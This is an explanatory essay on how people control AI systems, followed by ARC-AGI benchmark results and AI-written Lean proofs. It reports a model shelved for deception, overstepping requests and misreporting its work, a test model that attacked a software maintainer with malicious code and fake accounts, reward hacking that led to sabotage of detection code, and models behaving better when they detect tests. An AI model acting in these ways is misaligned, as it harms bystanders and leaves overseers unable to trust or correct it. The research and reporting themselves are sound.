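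A month before it published the new Spec, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could give an inaccurate account of what it had done.

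A model that goes further than the user asked does more harm if it also misreports what it did. The user can often undo the action if the report is honest. If the report is false, the user may not find out until the damage is done, and will have learned nothing about how to word the next request.

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that telling the model in a replay that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

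Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 such unsanctioned actions during its cyber testing, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 could evidently judge the attack correctly, but it did not reliably act on that judgement. This is a problem for any method of control that consists of teaching a model what its developers think is right.

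### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning can have side effects on conduct as well as style. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. In each example, a user asked for coding help and got a flawed program with no warning. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or personal advice.

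They then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this broad change emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, but this time the user in each example asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile. Both copies had learned to write the same programs, so the code alone can't have made the first one hostile. The first set of examples shows someone deceiving the people they are helping, and the model seems to have learned that character along with the code.

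Research at OpenAI supports this reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside the network that was linked to morally dubious characters in its original training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour, so this kind of damage may be easy to repair once someone notices it.

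Developers can also cause this kind of misalignment without using deliberately bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained a model on real programming tasks after giving it documents that described ways to cheat the automatic tests. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

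As a remedy, MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompts saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. As with the security class, what the model learned from an action depended on what the surrounding text implied about it.

The housing association would naturally check its fine-tuned model by reading some of the letters it writes to tenants. But if the association's old letters had subtly misled tenants about their right to repairs, the model might have learned to mislead people on other subjects too. The association would have to test the model on subjects unrelated to housing to find out.

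### Reading the network to control it

Engineers might be able to control a network more finely if they knew what each part of it did. They could then look for the part responsible for a fault and change only that. Researchers have long doubted that individual neurons could be used this way, because the standard view is that each one responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. For example, turning down a neuron involved in both flattery and French grammar would affect both.

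Two recent publications challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since they may do different jobs, and on that basis estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), researchers at Anthropic separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

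If this holds for the largest models, their parts would be much easier to label, but labels alone would not give people control. A neuron that only detects formal language might be active when the model drafts a contract, writes a condolence letter or recognises a phishing email that imitates a bank. Turning it down to make tenants' letters friendlier could affect all of these. The behaviour people want to change may also depend on thousands of neurons acting together, even if each has a clear function.

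The experiments on internal editing are more direct evidence that this approach could work. McCoy and colleagues changed how a model read a sentence, and Wang and colleagues increased and decreased a whole type of bad conduct. In both cases, specialists changed behaviour they already knew how to look for. To catch deception like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, engineers would need to find the relevant parts before the model had misled anyone, and show that changing them left its honest work intact.

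### Whether control is keeping up

Some evidence suggests that control is improving. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it is significantly harder to get the model to break its restrictions than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. The company bases this on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. It also monitors the model's complete record of work, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use such a model. In the academic experiments, larger models were easier to steer, and extra training cut steering error by more than half.

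The cancelled release can support either side. OpenAI found the problem in testing and cancelled the launch because of it, which is how a safety process is supposed to work. But OpenAI had been willing to release the previous model, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, came out of training too deceptive to sell, which suggests that the company was better at recognising bad conduct than at preventing it.

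Better test results are also becoming harder to interpret. When the UK institute replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to models behaving better when they detect a test. OpenAI's rule that models should treat side effects as real, even in an apparent test, addresses this problem if models follow it.

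Models do more on their own each year, which is the most worrying point for control. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of doing something its user has not authorised. The chance of at least one such action is about 2% on a 20-step job and 63% on a 1,000-step job. By METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If the number of steps grows in proportion and every step in a job is equally risky, the risk per step has to halve in the same period to keep the risk per job constant.

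## ARC-AGI, where symbolic search and neural networks face the same puzzles

Symbolic, neural and hybrid systems all attempt the same puzzles in the ARC-AGI tests, so their results can be compared more directly than those of systems that do different tasks. Comparing XCON's computer configurations with a language model's letters, for example, gives little evidence of which approach is more general. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the tests in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation he helped start, now runs them and an annual contest.

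### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet designed the puzzles around a definition of intelligence that he set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. A chess program may play superbly only because its programmers knew a lot about chess, or because it practised on millions of games. In simplified form, Chollet's measure is the average, over a range of tasks, of

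(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience).

The difficulty of generalising reflects how far a task goes beyond what the system has already seen. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it learns from practice. If two systems become equally good at the same task, but one needed ten times as much knowledge and practice, that one scores a tenth as high. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning.

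Each puzzle in the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, has two to six pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so neither a library of stored rules nor a network's memory of old puzzles contains the answer to a new one, and the network has only a few examples to learn from. But the rules all draw on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports that most people can solve most of the puzzles and that the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

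Here is a small puzzle of the same kind, in which 0 is a blank square and the other digits are colours:

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 8 6 | ? |
| 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 | 0 5 0 | 0 0 0 | ? |
| 0 0 0 | 2 0 3 | 4 0 0 | 4 5 0 | 0 7 0 | ? |

The coloured squares fall to the bottom of their columns. In the test grid, the 8 lands on top of the 7 and the 6 drops to the bottom row, so the rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are 0 0 0, 0 8 0 and 0 7 6.

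Sorting each column by colour number also fits both examples, and would put the 7 above the 8. Hardly anyone would think of it, because colours have no natural order for people, but that doesn't rule it out for a program that stores colours as digits.

### Searching through short programs

The symbolic approach is program search. A programmer writes a small language for grids, with instructions such as "for each column" and "move the blanks to the top". The computer then runs every program with one instruction, every program with two, and so on, until one turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid.

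A language with 64 instructions has 4,096 possible two-instruction programs. A computer that tests 10,000 programs a second would take under half a second to test them all, about 30 hours to test all five-instruction programs, and about 80 days to test all six-instruction programs.

Icecuber, the program that won a 2020 contest on the first ARC puzzles, searched in this way. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, it removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one, so the programs needed to solve them are longer. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that Icecuber scored 17.0% on the first version and 1.6% on the second.

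### AlexNot, a modern system with no neural network

Case and Danger built AlexNot to see how far a purely symbolic system could get. It judges a program by how well it compresses the examples, or how few bits it takes to describe them using the program. A program that gets some squares wrong can still help, but each correction adds bits to the description.

The puzzle above shows the principle, with illustrative prices. Choosing one of 64 instructions takes 6 bits. A correction takes about 7.5 bits, to pick one of the 18 squares in the two "after" grids and one of ten colours. The options then cost:

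- No rule, just a list of all 18 squares: about 60 bits.
- "Make everything blank", with five corrections: about 43 bits.
- "Move everything down one row", with three corrections: about 34 bits.
- "For each column, move the blanks to the top", with no corrections: 12 bits.

The last program wins because it is both short and accurate. AlexNot also keeps an approximate probability for each of many answers. The standard way to turn lengths into probabilities gives a description of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so the 12-bit program counts about 6 million times as much as the 34-bit one.

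Compression alone can't rule out "for each column, sort by colour number", which would also take 12 bits if the language had a sorting instruction. The designer can rule it out by omitting any instruction that treats colours as numbers. Case and Danger accept that compression isn't enough, and build further preferences into AlexNot's language and its perception of the grids.

To avoid testing every program, AlexNot uses evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of programs, changes the better ones and discards the worse ones. The program "move everything down one row" is wrong, but it compresses the examples better than blank grids do, so it can stay in the pool as a starting point. Hand-written pattern matchers, based on the same basic ideas as the puzzles, guide the search. In this puzzle, a matcher might detect that every column has the same colours before and after, which would favour programs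 that move squares within columns.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, or 16 of its 120 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost about $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the best entries in the 2025 contest, which ARC Prize lists at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at $0.20 a puzzle, over 5,000 times AlexNot's cost.

The comparison is imperfect because those entries faced a private set of puzzles that nobody outside ARC Prize had seen. Anyone can read the public puzzles, so the author of a pattern matcher could fit it to them, even by accident. ARC Prize chose the sets to be about equally hard for people, so that a score on one should predict a score on another. But with only 120 puzzles, chance alone could move AlexNot's score by about six points either way. The scores suggest that AlexNot did roughly as well as the third-placed entry, but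 they don't establish that it did better.

Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles. NVARC's score of 24.0% came from the final private set, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough guide to what AlexNot added. A gain is still plausible, because systems built so differently are likely to fail on different puzzles.

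A variant called AlexNot-ODE rediscovers known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data. This is some evidence that compression and search work outside grid puzzles, although equations need different building blocks. Case and Danger do not want AI to return to purely symbolic methods. They used Claude language models to help with AlexNot's code.

### Learning the rule from examples

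A network can attempt the same puzzle without anyone writing a language for grids. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, that starts untrained. The software turns each pair of grids into a string of tokens, and the network learns to predict the next token. Training also adjusts a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, which comes to represent that puzzle's rule. Given the test grid and those numbers, the network produces the answer square by square.

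Vakde trained the network on the examples from all the puzzles, including the puzzles it would be tested on, but withheld the test answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), Liao and Gu train a network only on the puzzle it has to solve. They aim to compress the puzzle as far as possible, as AlexNot does, so both neural and symbolic approaches use compression.

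The other neural method is to give the grids to a large language model as text and let it reason before it answers. Such a model has already learned about falling, counting and symmetry in training. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, worked this way.

### Models that propose programs and computers that check them

*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, October 2024) argued that neural networks alone would not solve the puzzles. In a typical hybrid, a language model proposes a program, and the computer runs it on the examples and reports the mistakes. On the falling-squares puzzle, the model might first write "move everything down one row". The computer would report three wrong squares, and the model would revise its program. Because the model proposes likely rules, the hybrid avoids most of the blind search, and running the programs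 on the examples catches many of the wrong guesses.

A program that passes the check can still be wrong, as the sorting rule is. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman reports a higher score in 2025 after replacing Python programs with instructions in plain English. English can describe shapes that are awkward to define in code, but the check can be less exact because a language model has to carry out the instructions and may make mistakes.

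Hybrids depend heavily on the model that makes the proposals. Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, used a network to guide a program search and kept training it on its own attempts. This did better than search without learning given the same number of tries, but solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Three months later, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reported 85.28% on the public set with an agent that writes and runs code. The agent is only 350 lines of Python around Claude Opus 4.6. The same code raised the scores of two older models by 10 and 20 points. Those gains are large, but much of the 85% must come from the newer model.

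### The record on the grid puzzles

ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' computers. It reserves the private set for contest programs, which run offline.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% before that year's contest to 55.5% after it, and that brute-force program search could have reached 49% as early as 2020. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% at about $200 a puzzle. The following month, Chollet wrote that passing this test shows a system has some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but gives little indication of how much (quoted in Willison, 2025).

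Results on ARC-AGI-2 supported that caution. In May 2025, the released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% on the newer benchmark as noise. Later that year, Berman's hybrid reached 29.4%, and NVARC won the contest with 24.0% on the private set. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

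Systems that run offline have nearly caught up. In the December 2026 contest results, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private set, and three other teams also passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*). A network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the leaderboard. It is far smaller than a large language model, but it beat every entry from the previous year.

### Games without instructions

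ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. At each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of allowed actions, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions players need the first time they play a game. To score 100%, a system has to finish every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median for people who completed that level.

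On ARC Prize's standard setup, the best language model scored 0.51% at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the top score to 7.78% in July, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 81.2%. On an adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

The adapted setup gave the model memory but no hints about the games. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels.

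Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. Most of its failures in the standard setup therefore probably happened because it lost information, not because it couldn't work out the rules. People keep their memories while they play, so the adapted score seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

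Hybrids did well on the games before Astra came out. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this method scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% for the model in the ordinary setup. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger setting or model and kept the better result. This inflates the score, but the gap is too large for reruns to explain all of it.

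Astra did something similar without being told to. In its notes, it described each game in a compact code of positions, rules and planned moves, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote a maze solver and a program to check its predictions against the game. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" for people who had argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world.

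The result supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful. It also supports LeCun and Browning's view that a network can learn to work with symbols, because nobody built this notation into Astra. Knoop and Chollet's advice to combine networks with programs was good in 2024, and most of the strongest offline systems whose workings are public seem to follow it. The advice has held up less well as a claim about what networks could never do alone.

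### Score, cost and readability

The table compares one system of each kind on ARC-AGI-2. The hybrid, from *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), uses an open language model that writes and tests programs.

| | AlexNot (symbolic) | NVARC (neural) | Frieder's system (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 13.33% | 24.0% | 87.22% |
| Puzzles | Public set | Private set | Contest leaderboard (hidden) |
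| Cost | $0.000035 a puzzle | $0.20 a puzzle | Up to 12 hours on four graphics processors for the whole run |
| What people can read | The program and all the reasoning behind it | The answer, but not the rule in the weights | The programs, but not why the model proposed them |
| Where its knowledge comes from | A hand-written language and pattern matchers | Training | A language model's training, plus tools built around it |

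AlexNot is by far the cheapest to run and the easiest to inspect, but it solves the fewest puzzles. Its low cost would matter a lot if more computing time raised its score, but the computation needed for program search grows quickly as rules get longer. The hybrid seems to offer the best value for someone who wants both accuracy and some control, because a person can read a program it proposes, correct a line and run it on many grids, and the same grid will always give the same result.

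The two Astra setups suggest that keeping a model's memory readable may lower its score. In the standard setup, the model carries its knowledge of the game from one turn to the next in notes that anyone can read. The adapted setup scores far higher, but it relies on saved reasoning that even ARC Prize can't see.

### How general are systems that solve the puzzles?

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence of one kind of generality. The model learned games it had not seen before, and on 96% of the levels it used fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

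The games are still a narrow sample of the world. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the ARC tests measure a talent for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Epoch AI's tests give some support to that possibility, since GPT-6.2 Astra fell well short of the employee standard in the same month it scored 100% on the games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It plans a fourth version of the tests for early 2027 to measure whether systems can invent new ideas.

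We also don't know how efficient these systems are by Chollet's original definition, which takes into account everything a system knew beforehand. Counting actions measures only the experience it gains inside a game. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of text. AlexNot learned from almost no data, but Case and Danger wrote much of what it needed into its language and pattern matchers, and that counts as prior knowledge too. People bring a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution has built into the brain. Nobody has a reliable way to put these on one scale, so although Astra is more efficient than a person in its moves, it hasn't been shown to be more efficient in its learning as a whole.

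The tests measure almost nothing about whether people can control a system. An agent does well on ARC-AGI-3 by exploring freely and working out the goal for itself. The housing association, however, needs a system that keeps to the goal it is given and asks before it experiments.

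## Mathematics, where neural networks write proofs and a symbolic program checks them

In mathematics, people can state a goal in advance, as a theorem in a formal language, and have a program reject every answer that misses it. A neural network writes a proof, and a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of a logic. This is the most successful division of labour between neural and symbolic AI so far. In November 2026 it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

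Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft in 2013. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that mathematicians can use in new proofs.

### A two-line theorem

This theorem says that adding a whole number to itself gives an even number. The proof is complete:

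```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for any natural number n, there is some k for which n + n = 2 × k. The second line proves this by using n itself as k. To show that n + n = 2 × n, it uses a library fact called `Nat.two_mul`, which is the equation 2 × n = n + n, and `symm` swaps the two sides.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. To check a proof, it works out the object's type and compares it with the type required. If the second line used n + 1 as k, Lean would require a proof that n + n = 2 × (n + 1). The library fact states that n + n = 2 × n, which doesn't match, so Lean would reject the proof. Lean has already checked the library fact's own proof, which relies on other checked facts, and so on down to the definitions and a few axioms.

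### The kernel, and a false proof that got past it

Lean is a large program, but only a small part, the kernel, checks whether a proof is valid. The rest helps people write proofs, and mistakes there do no harm as long as the kernel catches them. Anyone can also export a finished proof and run it through a separately written kernel, so an invalid proof would have to get past both.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 leads to 1 from any positive whole number. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel accepted the proof because it failed to check part of one kind of definition. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, accepted the same proof because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's bug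 already had a fix, and Lean's developers wrote one for theirs within an hour of the report.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, saw this as a reason not to store whole proofs for rechecking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

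That objection is weaker now. When OpenAI helped Lean's developers look for more kernel bugs, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, nanoda caught every bug they found. Lean now also comes with con-leche, a kernel with a mathematical proof of its own consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that a standard kind of set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which is slightly circular. Con-leche could also go wrong if the software that compiles or runs it has a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust. The resulting second kernel, con-ron, is unlikely to share such a bug.

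Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug in the kernel rather than do the harder work of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). A kernel is certain to reject false proofs only if the kernel itself is correct, but by late 2026 there was much better evidence that the available kernels were correct.

### AlphaGeometry

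Google DeepMind built two early systems that paired a neural network with a symbolic checker. AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, solved geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its symbolic program, which is separate from Lean, starts from the facts in a diagram and derives whatever follows by the rules of geometry. If the program gets stuck because a proof needs a point or line that isn't in the diagram, a language model suggests one and the program tries again.

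Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal.

AlphaGeometry learned without human proofs. Software drew random diagrams, derived facts from them and traced each fact back to the steps that produced it. When a proof used a point that the theorem's statement did not need, that point became an example of a useful addition to a diagram. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included such additions.

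The designers tested several methods on 30 olympiad problems:

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Best earlier program | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic program alone | 14 |
| The same program with hand-written advice on what to add | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, wrote its proofs in Lean. It needed far more practice problems than existed in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language, many of them in several ways, into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

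At each stage of a proof, Lean lists what remains to be shown. The network suggests possible next steps, gives each a probability P, and estimates how close the proof is to completion. A search program decides which step to explore. Programs of this family, which goes back to DeepMind's game-playing systems, pick the step with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n),

where Q is how good the step has looked so far, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has made nine tries. Eight went to step A, which has P = 0.6 and Q = 0.2, and one went to step B, which has P = 0.3 and Q = 0.1. A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.4, and B scores 0.1 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.55. The program tries B next, although B has looked worse so far, because it has hardly explored it.

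Lean checks every step and rejects invalid ones immediately. When the search completes a proof, the network trains on it and learns to suggest similar steps. Better suggestions let the next search solve harder problems, and those proofs become training data too. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each problem and trained on them before trying the original again.

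At the 2024 olympiad, people translated the problems into formal language by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Neither system solved the other two, which were both in combinatorics. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, but the systems needed up to three days for some problems.

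AI now does much of the translation, including translating whole proofs. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

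Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to judging such proofs, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It sets out four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the one people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

The first was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement before the proof existed.

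The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers the other three questions. Dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers made a separate file containing Mathlib's statement without the proof, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that exact statement. Lean's official kernel and several other kernels accepted an exported copy of the proof. The copy could not run code, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with the checks.

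Checking took far less effort than finding the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checker con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Another checker, Nanoda, took about 28 minutes. Neither time includes compiling the original code. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof had no extra assumptions added to it.

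Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that six kernels accepted this version.

People still don't have a complete explanation they can follow. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page working draft, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) is shorter but does not derive one essential bound. The Lean proof covers these gaps, so they don't cast doubt on the theorem, but mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true.

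### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a famous open problem. The other half is whether the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above that of empty space.

Here the formal statement needed more work. A group chaired by the physicist David Gross took on interpreting the result, according to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. OpenAI gave its proof materials to the group's five-member committee, which withheld them from publication during its review. By early November, the committee was checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In the committee's later report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence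 of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues say OpenAI's first theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. On 25 November, the committee released all the OpenAI material it still held.

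### What Lean controls

Lean gives people unusually firm control over one property of a network's output, which is whether the proof establishes the formal statement. That control does not depend on which network wrote the proof, how its developers trained it or what prompt it received. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work, but a false description of a proof does not change the result of Lean's check.

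A formal statement can easily differ from what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A correct formal version is that for every number N, there is a prime p larger than N for which p + 2 is also prime. If the author forgets "larger than N", choosing p = 3 is enough to prove the statement, and every kernel will accept the proof.

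Buzzard's guide gives an example of a subtler mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that says "natural" instead of "positive" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove, like the one about twin primes, is more dangerous.

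Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some exceptional groups.

Mismatches between Lean code and the text it accompanies are common enough to matter. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. The Xena Project found that in about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that it did. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, examined the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 of the site's descriptions claimed more than the files proved.

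A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In September, OpenAI released a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an added force, can break down in finite time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records disputes over credit and over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a further criticism by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. The Lean proof can still be valid, but it doesn't show that the written argument is valid.

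Mathematicians have set up a registry of checked results, called Palomar, to help people who are not experts in Lean. In the announcement, *Palomar*, Tao (2026) lists matching the formal statement to its informal description as a separate task from checking the proof.

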